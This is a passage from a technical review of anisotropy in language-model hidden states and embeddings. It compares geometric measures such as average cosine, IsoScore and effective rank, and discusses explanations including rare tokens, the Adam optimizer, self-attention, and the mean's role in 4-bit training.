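Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, use this ratio to track how the mean grows during training. The average squared length is V + ‖μ‖², where V is the total variance, so R² is the share that comes from the offset. R is 0 when the mean is at the origin and approaches 1 when the offset is much larger than the spread. It is 0.95 for the shifted cloud and 0 for the stretched one. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the hidden states leaves R unchanged.

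If all the vectors have the same length, as they do after RMSNorm without its gain, R² is practically equal to the average cosine. Otherwise they can differ, because longer vectors have more weight in R. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure that divides by the average length instead. It is never smaller than R, since the average length can't exceed the root-mean-square length.

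Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, tested whether layers with a longer mean vector also have a higher average cosine. They found no reliable relation in GPT-2 or in several speech and image models, and concluded that a shared drift of the representations does not generally explain anisotropy. However, they did not divide the length of the mean vector by the typical length of a hidden state, which can change a great deal between layers. A high average cosine always means that hidden states tend to point in a common direction, so these changes in length probably explain why they found no relation.

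### Measures of spread

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular axes through a cloud of points, ordered from the most variance to the least. The variances along these axes are written λ₁, …, λ_d. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) defines anisotropy as the first axis's share of the total variance, λ₁/(λ₁ + … + λ_d). It is 0.9 for the stretched cloud and 1/4,096 for the shifted one.

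These figures hold only if one subtracts the mean first, as Razzhigaev and colleagues do. Otherwise the offset counts as variance, and the shifted cloud also gets a share of 0.9. Cao and colleagues did not subtract the mean when they found that, in one deep layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, the mean had a cosine of nearly 0.99 with the leading component. A large mean brings the leading component closer to the mean's direction, so this result confirms that the offset is large but does not show that hidden states vary most along the mean.

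The first component's share also ignores how the remaining variance is distributed. One can add up the shares of more components, but must then choose how many to include. *Metis* (2025) sets the cut-off where the curve of singular values bends most sharply. By that rule, about 3 percent of the components dominate the activations of a Llama 3 8B model.

Effective rank avoids a cut-off. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, give the usual formula,

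effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k),

where p_k is the k-th singular value of the data matrix divided by the sum of them all. The result lies between 1 and d, and some papers divide it by d. If one has subtracted the mean, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, which gives the many small components a lot of weight. The stretched cloud has an effective rank of about 3,390 out of 4,096, although a single axis holds 90 percent of its variance. Putting the variances themselves into the formula would give 3.2. A reported effective rank thus means little unless one knows which version the researchers used.

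Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, start from a strict definition: a cloud is isotropic if its covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so that it varies equally in all directions. They list the variances along the principal axes, rescale the list to a fixed length, measure its distance from a list of ones and convert the distance into a score between 0 and 1. The steps simplify to

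IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1), where k = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

A cloud of points that varies equally along 50 of 4,096 axes and not at all along the others has an IsoScore of 0.012. The researchers tested five measures, including IsoScore, on artificial clouds with known properties. IsoScore met all six of their requirements, while average cosine similarity met only the requirement that rotating the cloud should not change the result.

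IsoScore is biased because it squares the variances, which lets the largest one dominate. A score near 0 can mean that the data occupy few directions, or that they occupy thousands and one of them has an enormous variance. Small samples also reduce high scores much more than low ones. For example, 5,000 points drawn from a perfectly isotropic Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions score only about 0.55.

Another measure comes from work by Arora and colleagues on word vectors. For a unit vector c, the partition function Z(c) is the sum of exp(c·x) over all the vectors x. The measure is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, so 1 means no direction stands out. Checking every direction is impossible, so researchers try only the principal axes of the data, computed without subtracting the mean.

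An offset, a stretch and a larger overall scale all lower this ratio. It is almost 0 for both the shifted and the stretched cloud. Shrinking both clouds by a factor of 1,000 raises the ratios to 0.83 and 0.98, even though it changes no angle and no share of variance. The exponential makes the measure depend heavily on the vectors' lengths, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as independent of them. In most of the 108 small models they trained, the ratio stayed near 0.5.

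### A few very long vectors

Real hidden states can include a few vectors that are much longer than the rest. Attention sinks, for example, often have massive activations, which are extreme values in one coordinate at only a few token positions. Suppose 99 percent of the vectors come from the standard Gaussian cloud, while the other 1 percent all point the same way and have a length of 6,400, a hundred times the usual. The table compares this mixture with the two earlier clouds. The last three measures are computed after subtracting the mean.

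| Measure | Shifted cloud | Stretched cloud | Cloud with 1% giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| R | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Share of first component | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Effective rank | 4,096 | 3,390 | 1,980 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.000005 |

If one vector in a hundred is extreme, it can make the whole set look almost one-dimensional by IsoScore and by the first principal component's share of the variance, even when the other 99 are spread evenly. Researchers who find a dominant component should therefore check whether it disappears when they leave out the first token and other positions with extreme vectors.

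Subtracting the mean, a common remedy for anisotropy, raises the average cosine in this case from almost 0 to 0.48. The giant vectors shift the mean 64 away from the origin, so the subtraction moves every ordinary vector by 64 in the opposite direction. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) states that average cosine is 0 for any data with a mean of zero. This is true of clouds that are symmetric about the origin, but not in general, because vectors can average to zero when their unit vectors do not.

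### The narrow cone

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) popularized the idea that language models' representations occupy a narrow cone. The study measured how much a word's vector changes with its context in three models: BERT and GPT-2, which are transformers, and ELMo, which uses an older design. The test sentences contained the same words in different contexts, such as "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog and in one about bacon.

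Ethayarajh measured the average cosine between occurrences of the same word. A value of 0.95 suggests that context hardly matters if unrelated words have a much lower average cosine, but it suggests the opposite if their average is 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore used the average cosine between randomly chosen words as a baseline, which became the study's best-known result. It was above zero in every layer of the three models except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the twelfth and last layer.

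Following Mimno and Thompson's earlier work on word vectors, Ethayarajh interpreted these numbers to mean that the vectors lie in a cone, which gets narrower as the average cosine A rises. The average cosine between the vectors and the cone's axis is √A, as derived above, so A = 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees, which is not narrow, and A = 0.99 to about 6 degrees. In high dimensions the cone can also be hollow, with almost no points near its axis. Practically every point of the shifted Gaussian cloud lies about 18 degrees from the axis.

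A cloud of vectors of any shape fits inside a narrow cone from the origin if it is far enough away. Rudman and colleagues therefore dispute that contextual representations necessarily form a narrow cone. They agree that these models use their dimensions unevenly, with IsoScores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. In a space of 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 would still correspond to about 139 evenly used directions. They also found no significant drop in IsoScore from early to late layers, so the steep rise in GPT-2's average cosine need not involve a change of shape.

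A later study reported much lower average cosines than Ethayarajh's and attributed the difference to sampling noise, because some earlier studies had used as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise is unlikely to explain a large gap, since the standard error for 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts or in the choice of tokens are a more plausible cause.

### One to five channels

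Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate, or channel, contributes to the high cosines. A cosine is a sum with one term per channel, so averaging each term over many pairs gives that channel's contribution. They did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four transformers with 768 channels each. In the final layers, one to three channels accounted for most of the average cosine.

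| Model, final layer | Average cosine | Share from top channel | Share from top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 0.37 | 69% | 70% |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 0.88 | 97% | 98% |

In XLNet's final layer, one channel had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing the five channels that contributed most to the average cosine left it at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model.

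The dominant channels vary from token to token, so they largely determine which tokens appear similar. A large channel with a constant value would instead raise all cosines about equally and leave their ranking intact. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top channel from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained less than 3 percent of the variance in the old ones. Yet in GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dominant channels to zero barely changed the models' predictions.

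As a remedy, they recommend standardization, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, z = (x − μ)/σ, so that all channels have the same scale. They tested it on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity, averaging each word's vectors over hundreds of sentences. Standardization brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in almost every layer, except some early layers of BERT. The final layers had seemed to lose information about word meaning, but after standardization they did about as well as the middle ones.

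Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant channels have exceptionally high variance. The cloud in those layers is both shifted and stretched, and subtracting the mean corrects only the shift.

Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few outlier channels. This is right about cosine as a guide to word meaning, but the vectors really are offset from the origin. Channel i contributes almost exactly ūᵢ² to the average cosine, where ū is the average unit vector, so if one channel contributes 97 percent, ū lies nearly along that channel's axis. Like any statement about single coordinates, this depends on the coordinate system. It would no longer hold if the residual stream were rotated, and standardization would then work less well.

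### Measurements on newer models

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, measured average cosine and IsoScore in nine open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, using sentences in 30 languages. In the final layer of every model, languages with less training text tended to have a higher average cosine and a lower IsoScore. The rank correlation between the amount of training text and the average cosine ranged from −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. A figure for a model's anisotropy is therefore incomplete unless the language of the sample is reported with it.

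They then trained the models further on ten African languages, penalizing either high average cosine or low IsoScore in the final layer. The cosine penalty lowered the average cosine of Qwen 3 8B by 0.69 and left its IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. The IsoScore penalty raised the IsoScore of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.027, which corresponds to using about 110 more directions evenly. Its average cosine fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.02 from the extra training alone. Offset and spread can thus be changed separately in trained models, as they can in artificial point clouds.

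Uneven spread is also common in current transformers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared Pythia, Falcon, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with Mamba models, which process text without attention. The transformers had much lower IsoScores and a far more dominant first component, measured on about 500,000 hidden states per model. They also tested one Pythia and one Mamba model on five different samples of the same kind of text, and the measurements varied by at most about 1 percent in any layer.

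Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also trained simple classifiers to read facts, such as a person's occupation, from the hidden states. Removing the leading components reduced accuracy by similar amounts in the transformers and the Mamba models, even though the first component held far more of the variance in the transformers. A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor estimate of how much information it carries.

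Cao and colleagues tracked the offset, as measured by R, through the training of Qwen3-0.6B and found that it generally increased, most clearly in the early and middle layers. In a deep layer late in training, almost all hidden states had a positive cosine with the mean, while their cosines with the second component were of both signs. The offset also accounted for most of the extreme values by the end of training. Among the largest 0.1 percent of entries in deep layers, the mean's median share of the squared value rose from a negligible level to about 95 percent.

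## Why representations drift away from the origin

A new model's token vectors are random and spread evenly around the origin, so any large shared offset must develop during training. Researchers have attributed it to the way the loss function treats rare tokens, to the Adam optimizer and to self-attention. The first two explanations concern the rows of the unembedding matrix and the third concerns hidden states, so evidence for one need not count against another.

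### Rare tokens

Let x be the normalized final hidden state, w_i the row of the unembedding matrix for token i, and p_i the probability the model gives that token. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_t, where t is the token that actually comes next (the target). The gradient for each row is

∂L/∂w_i = (p_i − δ_it) x,

where δ_it is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient. The target's row therefore moves by η(1 − p_t)x, towards the hidden state, and every other row moves by −ηp_i x, directly away from it.

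Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "Lyon" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.2. The row for "Paris" moves by 0.3ηx and the row for "Lyon" by −0.1ηx. The movements of the other rows add up to −0.2ηx.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, built an explanation of anisotropy on these pushes. A rare token is hardly ever the target, so nearly every hidden state pushes its row away. In the extreme case, a token never occurs in the training data at all. Its row w then affects the loss only by competing with other tokens, and training minimizes the average over all contexts of

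log(exp(w·x) + C),

where C is the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated scores in that context. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving w further along it always lowers the loss, and the row heads for infinity. Gao and colleagues prove that such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In other words, all the hidden states must lie on one side of some plane through the origin.

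They argue that LayerNorm almost certainly puts all the hidden states on the same side of a plane through the origin. If we divide each coordinate of an output by its gain γ_i and add up the results, the normalized part contributes nothing, because its coordinates sum to zero. The total is therefore Σβ_i/γ_i for every hidden state. Unless that total is exactly zero, all the outputs lie on one side of such a plane, though possibly very close to it. RMSNorm gives no such guarantee, so in a Llama model the hidden states must already lean in a shared direction for the argument to work. The argument can then explain how their offset spreads to the rows, but not how it began.

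Rare tokens do occur occasionally, so Gao and colleagues split the data into sentences with and without a given token. The set of sentences without one rare token is almost the same as the set without another, so most of the data pushes both tokens' rows towards nearly the same place. Under certain conditions on the loss, the few sentences that contain a token can move its row's best position only a little.

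In a translation model trained on English and German, nearly all pairs of token embeddings had positive cosines, as this account predicts. The model uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output, so its token embeddings are also the rows of the output matrix. Gao and colleagues then added the average cosine between rows to the loss as a penalty. This lowered a language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points and raised translation scores by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the penalty is insufficient, because the rows can still degenerate under certain conditions.

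Biś and colleagues (2021) gave a simpler account, called the common enemies effect. At each training step, every embedding except the target's moves in the same direction, away from the current hidden state. That direction can change between steps, so the account doesn't require a single direction opposed to every hidden state. BERT's vocabulary allows a natural test because it includes 994 placeholder tokens that never occurred in training. Their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of a group of very rare tokens, but only 0.27 with those of a group of frequent ones.

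Biś and colleagues also disputed that the embeddings form a cone. They found that the embeddings had all drifted in a common direction, and that subtracting their mean left them almost perfectly isotropic. They measured isotropy with the partition-function ratio, which is close to 1 for almost any centred cloud of short vectors, so the result is better evidence that the embeddings drifted than that the centred cloud is isotropic.

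### The Adam optimizer

The common enemies account ignores the size of the pushes. In the "Paris" example, the movements are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 times ηx, which add up to zero. This happens at every step, because the probabilities sum to one:

Σ_i (p_i − δ_it) x = (1 − 1) x = 0.

The same result follows from the softmax symmetry described earlier. Adding the same vector to every row changes no prediction, so the loss has no gradient in that direction. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) would therefore leave the mean of the rows unchanged. Rare tokens could still drift one way, but other tokens would have to move the opposite way to balance them. Momentum doesn't change this, because it averages past gradients in the same way for every row.

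Adam can stop the movements of the output rows from summing to zero, because it divides each parameter's average gradient by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v during training and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, with an average R² of 0.85. For the same gradient, a token that is 10,000 times rarer than another would therefore take steps about 100 times as large. Suppose the movements of "Paris", "Lyon" and the remaining tokens were 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, which sum to zero. If Adam multiplied them by 1, 3 and 10, the total would be 0.3 − 0.3 − 2 = −2. The rows would move away from the hidden state as a group, and since the loss is flat in that direction, its gradient would not move them back.

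The researchers propose Coupled Adam, which averages v over the whole vocabulary and uses that average for every row, so the movements cancel again. They trained pairs of models that differed only in this averaging. In the table, the offset is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding, and word similarity is the correlation between cosines and human ratings. Each cell lists standard Adam first, then Coupled Adam.

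| Parameters, training tokens | Offset | Word similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.57 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.03 → 0.58 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.66 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
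| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.67 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

Switching from Adam to Coupled Adam removed most of the offset in every pair, which is strong evidence that Adam causes it. The effect on prediction was much smaller. Models of the two larger sizes did slightly worse with Coupled Adam when trained on roughly the compute-optimal amount of data. With four times as much data, they did better by 0.002 or less, in a single run each.

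Some offset remained in the largest models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying the embedding matrix causes it, though they did not test this. Their calculation covers only the output layer, but a tied embedding also receives gradients from its use at the input, and those need not sum to zero.

They also trained the smallest model's embeddings with SGD, keeping Adam for everything else. The offset stayed at or below 0.02, as expected from the theory. After a search for a suitable learning rate, this setup reached a loss of 3.00 on 20 billion tokens, better than standard Adam's 3.03 but worse than Coupled Adam's 2.97.

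Another test used Coupled Adam with embedding steps up to about six times larger. The offset rose only from 0.03 to 0.06, but the partition-function ratio fell from 0.83 to 0.01, mainly because the vectors became several times longer.

Coupled Adam averages over tokens but still scales each coordinate separately, so there is no reason to expect it to remove the special coordinates that Caples and Neuhaus traced to Adam.

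### Self-attention

A drift among the rows of the unembedding matrix need not affect hidden states in the middle of a model, which are several layers away from it. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey and colleagues measured anisotropy as the average cosine in ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM. Rare tokens should matter less in these models because they read and predict characters or bytes instead of words. All three had high values in at least one layer, and the values seemed even higher than in models with word-level vocabularies or training objectives. This weakens the argument from rare tokens but does not refute it, because some bytes are also very rare in English text.

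Speech and images have no written vocabulary. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most vision transformers had anisotropic layers, but ViT had low values throughout and MiT appeared isotropic. Most of the convolutional networks, which process images mainly by combining neighbouring patches, were isotropic. Some of them use batch normalization, which subtracts the mean, but ConvNeXt does not and was still isotropic.

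Godey and colleagues fed random embeddings into an untrained BERT block to see what attention does before any learning, adding the same vector to every embedding. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings was slightly higher after the block than before it, whatever the length of the added vector. This is likely because attention averages vectors from many positions. Suppose a shared offset accounts for 10 percent of the average squared length of these vectors, and the rest varies independently. An equal average over 100 positions keeps the offset but divides the variance by 100, so the offset now accounts for about 92 percent. The block adds this average to the original hidden state, which dilutes the effect. Averaging can strengthen an existing offset, but it can't create one from vectors whose mean is zero.

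Godey and colleagues propose that training also encourages anisotropy because models benefit from sharp attention, which concentrates on a few positions. Attention takes the dot product of a query vector from one position with a key vector from each position, and softmax turns these products into weights. Across the training checkpoints of a BERT model, the mean query and mean key in most attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) came to point in similar or opposite directions. This increased the magnitude of their dot product, and attention became sharper over the same period.

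The link between the two changes is less direct than it appears. Write each query as the mean query q̄ plus a remainder a_i, and each key as the mean key k̄ plus a remainder b_j. Then

q_i·k_j = q̄·k̄ + a_i·k̄ + q̄·b_j + a_i·b_j.

If each query is written as the mean query plus a deviation, q̄ + a_i, and each key as k̄ + b_j, then in BERT the terms q̄·k̄ and a_i·k̄ are the same for every position j and cancel in the softmax. A large dot product between the mean query and the mean key therefore cannot sharpen attention. The term q̄·b_j can sharpen it by raising the scores of the same keys for every query, as happens at an attention sink. A shared offset among queries could thus be useful to a model, while one among keys has no direct effect on the weights. The cancellation is not exact in Llama, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. Godey and colleagues describe their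 evidence as correlational, and they did not show that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

Better evidence comes from hybrid models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who found transformers far more anisotropic than Mamba models, also examined Jamba2, which has both attention and Mamba layers. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a fixed-size memory rather than attending to every earlier position. In Jamba2, the share of variance along the first principal component rose after each attention layer and declined steadily over the Mamba layers that followed. These layers share a vocabulary, a data set and a training run, so neither rare tokens alone nor the optimizer alone can explain the alternation.

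This evidence concerns the spread of the cloud, whereas the average cosines of Godey and colleagues concern its offset. A few extreme vectors could also produce much of the pattern. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used 1,500 text samples with about 500,000 tokens, so the first tokens of the samples make up 0.3 percent of the data. If the hidden states of these first tokens pointed the same way and were about 18 times as long as the others, they alone would account for half the variance. Attention layers would then matter because they create attention sinks, and the ordinary hidden states might be spread quite evenly.

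### Tied matrices and the Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024) argued in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the architecture does not necessarily produce anisotropy. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to Pythia's separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices plausibly contributes to the drift. Gradients shift the unembedding rows, and in a tied model this shift gives all hidden states a shared component from the start, whereas in an untied model it stays out of the residual stream. But separate matrices do not guarantee isotropy. Qwen 3 8B has them, and its average cosine similarity was high before Meyer and Buys penalized it. Pythia differs from other models in more than its separate matrices, since it also runs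 attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel.

The large Pythia models show that a transformer can do without a strong offset. Their variance may still be spread unevenly, since Pythia was among the transformers with low IsoScores in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's comparison.

### Gradients along dominant directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, measured how much each token's embedding moved during training. They took the token's embeddings from a series of checkpoints after the initial warm-up and calculated their average distance from their mean. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. Adam's larger steps for rare tokens could contribute to this. In EuroBERT, which learns by filling in masked words from a deliberately balanced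 set of languages, the correlation was −0.2 in the smaller model and +0.1 in the larger.

Bernas and colleagues also offer a theory of why hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. They assume that, near any given point, representations lie close to a smooth curved surface. Moving a small distance t along this surface changes the distance from the plane tangent at that point by only about t², so a step of 0.1 leads to a distance of about 0.01. The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the matrix's input, so weights applied to the tangent directions receive updates of order t, while those applied to the perpendicular directions receive updates of order t². The layer comes to rely more on the tangent directions, which strengthens their gradients further.

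To test this in ten models, they used early hidden states to find the main directions of variation around selected tokens. They then compared the gradient along those directions with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, the squared gradient per direction was often more than ten times larger along the main directions, but the effect usually weakened later. In EuroBERT-610m, the ratio fell from 21 to 2.3 at the middle layer but rose from 69 to 256 at the first layer's output.

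The test gives only limited support to the theory, because the gradient contains the hidden states as a factor. Directions in which these states vary strongly will tend to have large gradients whether or not the data lie on a curved surface. Both the theory and the test subtract a local mean first, so they may help explain why a cloud of representations becomes stretched, but not why it leaves the origin.

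### Batch size and weight decay

Training settings also shape the geometry. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size (the amount of text processed before each update), the learning rate, and the weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step). Larger batches and stronger weight decay both gave the unembedding matrix a higher effective rank, meaning its rows spread across more directions.

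The researchers suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches, while rare tokens contribute sparse and inconsistent gradients. They suggest that weight decay matters because it controls the effective learning rate. A simpler reason to expect weight decay to limit drift is that it pulls every row, and hence their mean, towards the origin. This cannot be the whole explanation, because effective rank depends on spread as well as offset.

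The geometry of the unembedding matrix's rows poorly predicted that of the hidden states. In these models, final-layer hidden states had a high effective rank and low average cosines, and their geometry varied much less across training setups than that of the rows. Explaining drift in the unembedding matrix therefore does not by itself explain anisotropy inside the model.

### How the causes fit together

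Most of these causes are compatible. The loss pushes the embeddings of rare tokens away from the current hidden state, and Adam's scaling turns these pushes, which would otherwise cancel, into a shift of all the rows of the output embedding matrix. If the input and output embedding matrices are tied, the shift enters the residual stream, where attention can strengthen it.

Researchers disagree mainly about how much each step contributes to the offset of hidden states. The Coupled Adam experiments settle the question for token embeddings in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, because changing only the optimizer nearly removed the offset. No experiment of similar quality exists for attention. One possible test is to train pairs of models with standard and Coupled Adam and compare the average cosine similarity between hidden states at every layer. If it were lower at every layer with Coupled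 Adam, the drift of the embeddings would be the main source of the offset. If it stayed high in the middle layers, attention or the feed-forward blocks would have to produce an offset of their own.

The claim that anisotropy is inherent to transformers is too strong if it refers to the offset from the origin, because some Pythia and vision models are exceptions. The case that attention makes hidden states vary unevenly is stronger, but researchers still need to separate this from the effect of a few extreme vectors.

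### Is anisotropy a defect?

Gao and colleagues considered anisotropy harmful because words that "huddle together" seem to leave a model less room to express differences in meaning. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributed degenerate text to anisotropic token representations. It introduced a training objective that spreads the representations apart and a new method of choosing each next token, which together substantially improved the text. Because the improvement came from both changes together, it does not establish that anisotropy caused the degenerate text.

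Other results suggest that anisotropy does not always hurt performance. Bernas and colleagues cite *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* as evidence that keeping or even increasing anisotropy during training can improve performance on many tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues mention work in which restoring isotropy often brought no statistically significant gain, and other work in which anisotropy did not harm text clustering.

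In the most systematic experiments, the best models often had a high effective rank, but many models with a high rank did badly. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40 to 80 percent of its maximum. The smallest models predicted text best with weak weight decay, which lowered their rank. Very large batches kept the rank high but did not always improve the loss. Average cosine and the partition-function ratio did not predict performance any more reliably than effective rank did.

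Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined a case in which low rank had seemed to harm a model. Late in Pythia-14M's training, its predictions get worse as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. They trained a model with the same configuration, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran one after the other. This model showed neither change. Another version, trained on less data and with smaller batches, had a much lower rank, but its predictions did not get worse either. Low rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline, and both may result from something else in Pythia's design or training.

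There is little evidence that anisotropy in itself harms next-token prediction. It is a problem when cosines between token embeddings are used to compare meanings, as the large gains in word similarity under Coupled Adam show. Low effective rank also seems to cause practical problems when engineers compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, some of the smallest models predicted text well despite extremely low rank, but lost much of that ability after compression.

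## What the mean vector and the outlier channels do

Write each vector that enters a linear layer as the mean μ plus a remainder r. The layer computes

W(μ + r) = Wμ + Wr,

and Wμ is the same for every token. A shared offset therefore acts as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. The linear layers of Llama models have no bias parameters, so they may have a use for such a constant. Whether they do use it has to be tested separately for the mean of all hidden states and for the extreme values that a few channels take at a few positions.

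### The mean in 4-bit training

Cao and colleagues found that the mean vector of Qwen3-0.6B grows during training and accounts for most of the largest values in deep layers. They also measured the mean vector before and after each operation inside a layer. Early in training, attention and feed-forward blocks both increased its length relative to the typical length of individual vectors. Late in training, the feed-forward blocks did most of the amplifying, while attention mainly changed the mean vector's direction.

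An offset makes extreme values common. In a normally distributed channel with a standard deviation of 1, about two values in a billion lie more than 6 from zero if the mean is 0, but about one in six do if the mean is 5.

Such values make it harder to train with 4-bit numbers, which save memory and time. In the format that Cao and colleagues used, a number can have only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Small blocks of neighbouring entries share a scale factor, which has to be large enough for the biggest entry in the block. If that entry is 60, the factor is 10 and the smallest magnitude above zero becomes 5, so ordinary entries of about 1 round to zero.

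The Averis method computes each channel's mean over the tokens in a batch, subtracts it, and rounds the mean and the remainder separately. It then multiplies both by the weights and adds the results. If most of the 60 was the channel's mean, the remainder is no larger than its neighbours and the scale factor can be small.

Plain 4-bit training of Qwen3-0.6B on 100 billion tokens ended with a loss 2.70 percent above that of 16-bit training. Averis reduced the gap to 1.19 percent. A competing method from NVIDIA, which mixes neighbouring entries to spread out large values, reduced it to 2.05 percent, and combining the two methods reduced it to 0.94 percent. In a model with 7 billion parameters, of which 1.5 billion are active for any one token, the gap was smaller and fell only from 1.03 to 0.81 percent. These long runs simulated 4-bit arithmetic on older hardware.

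Averis keeps the mean but stores it separately, so the network computes the same function as before, apart from rounding. Its success confirms that the mean causes many of the extreme values, but doesn't show whether the model needs the mean.

### A default prediction

Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, studied what a mean state represents in a 130-million-parameter model that is not a transformer. The model carries a single vector of 2,496 coordinates from token to token and updates it each time with the same layer and a memory matrix. Its perplexity was 18.06, compared with 16.05 for a 12-layer transformer of the same size.

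The mean of this state has a length of about 107, and a typical state has one of about 132. Wang gives the ratio as 58 percent, but these lengths make it 81 percent. The higher figure also fits the cosine between states far apart in a text, which levels off near 0.65, about the square of 0.81.

When Wang multiplied the mean by the output matrix, as if it were an ordinary state, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all among the most common function tokens, such as the comma, "and", "the" and "in". The rank correlation between these scores and token frequency was 0.46 over the whole vocabulary. When the average of the token embeddings was decoded in the same way, its top ten included none of these tokens. The mean state therefore resembles a default guess, which the rest of each state adjusts to fit the context.

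If the mean state only raised the scores of function tokens, a bias in the output layer could replace it. Wang added such a bias to a smaller, 50-million-parameter model and trained it for 8,000 steps. The bias came to raise the scores of the same function tokens, but the mean state shrank by only 6 percent, from 64.5 to 60.3. Wang suggests that the mean state also does something else, such as stabilizing the length that RMSNorm divides by.

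Part of this should carry over to transformers. In a Llama model, the final hidden state also passes through RMSNorm and an output matrix without a bias, and the best guess without any context is still the token frequencies. The prediction hubs that Nielsen and colleagues found in five transformers were tokens of the same kind. But the argument applies only to the last layer. Wang's model uses one vector as its memory, its working state and its prediction. The middle layers of a transformer do not have to produce a prediction, so their mean need not decode to anything. Wang also trained only one model of each kind and did not test how removing the mean affects the predictions.

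### Subtracting the mean

Researchers have long removed the mean from vectors before analysing them. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. They subtracted the common mean and then removed a few of the directions with the most variance. The processed vectors did better on word similarity, analogies, grouping words into categories, sentence similarity and text classification, in several languages. Timkey and van Schijndel's results on cosines extend this to hidden states. In both cases, removing these components helps an analyst compare vectors, but a running model may still use them.

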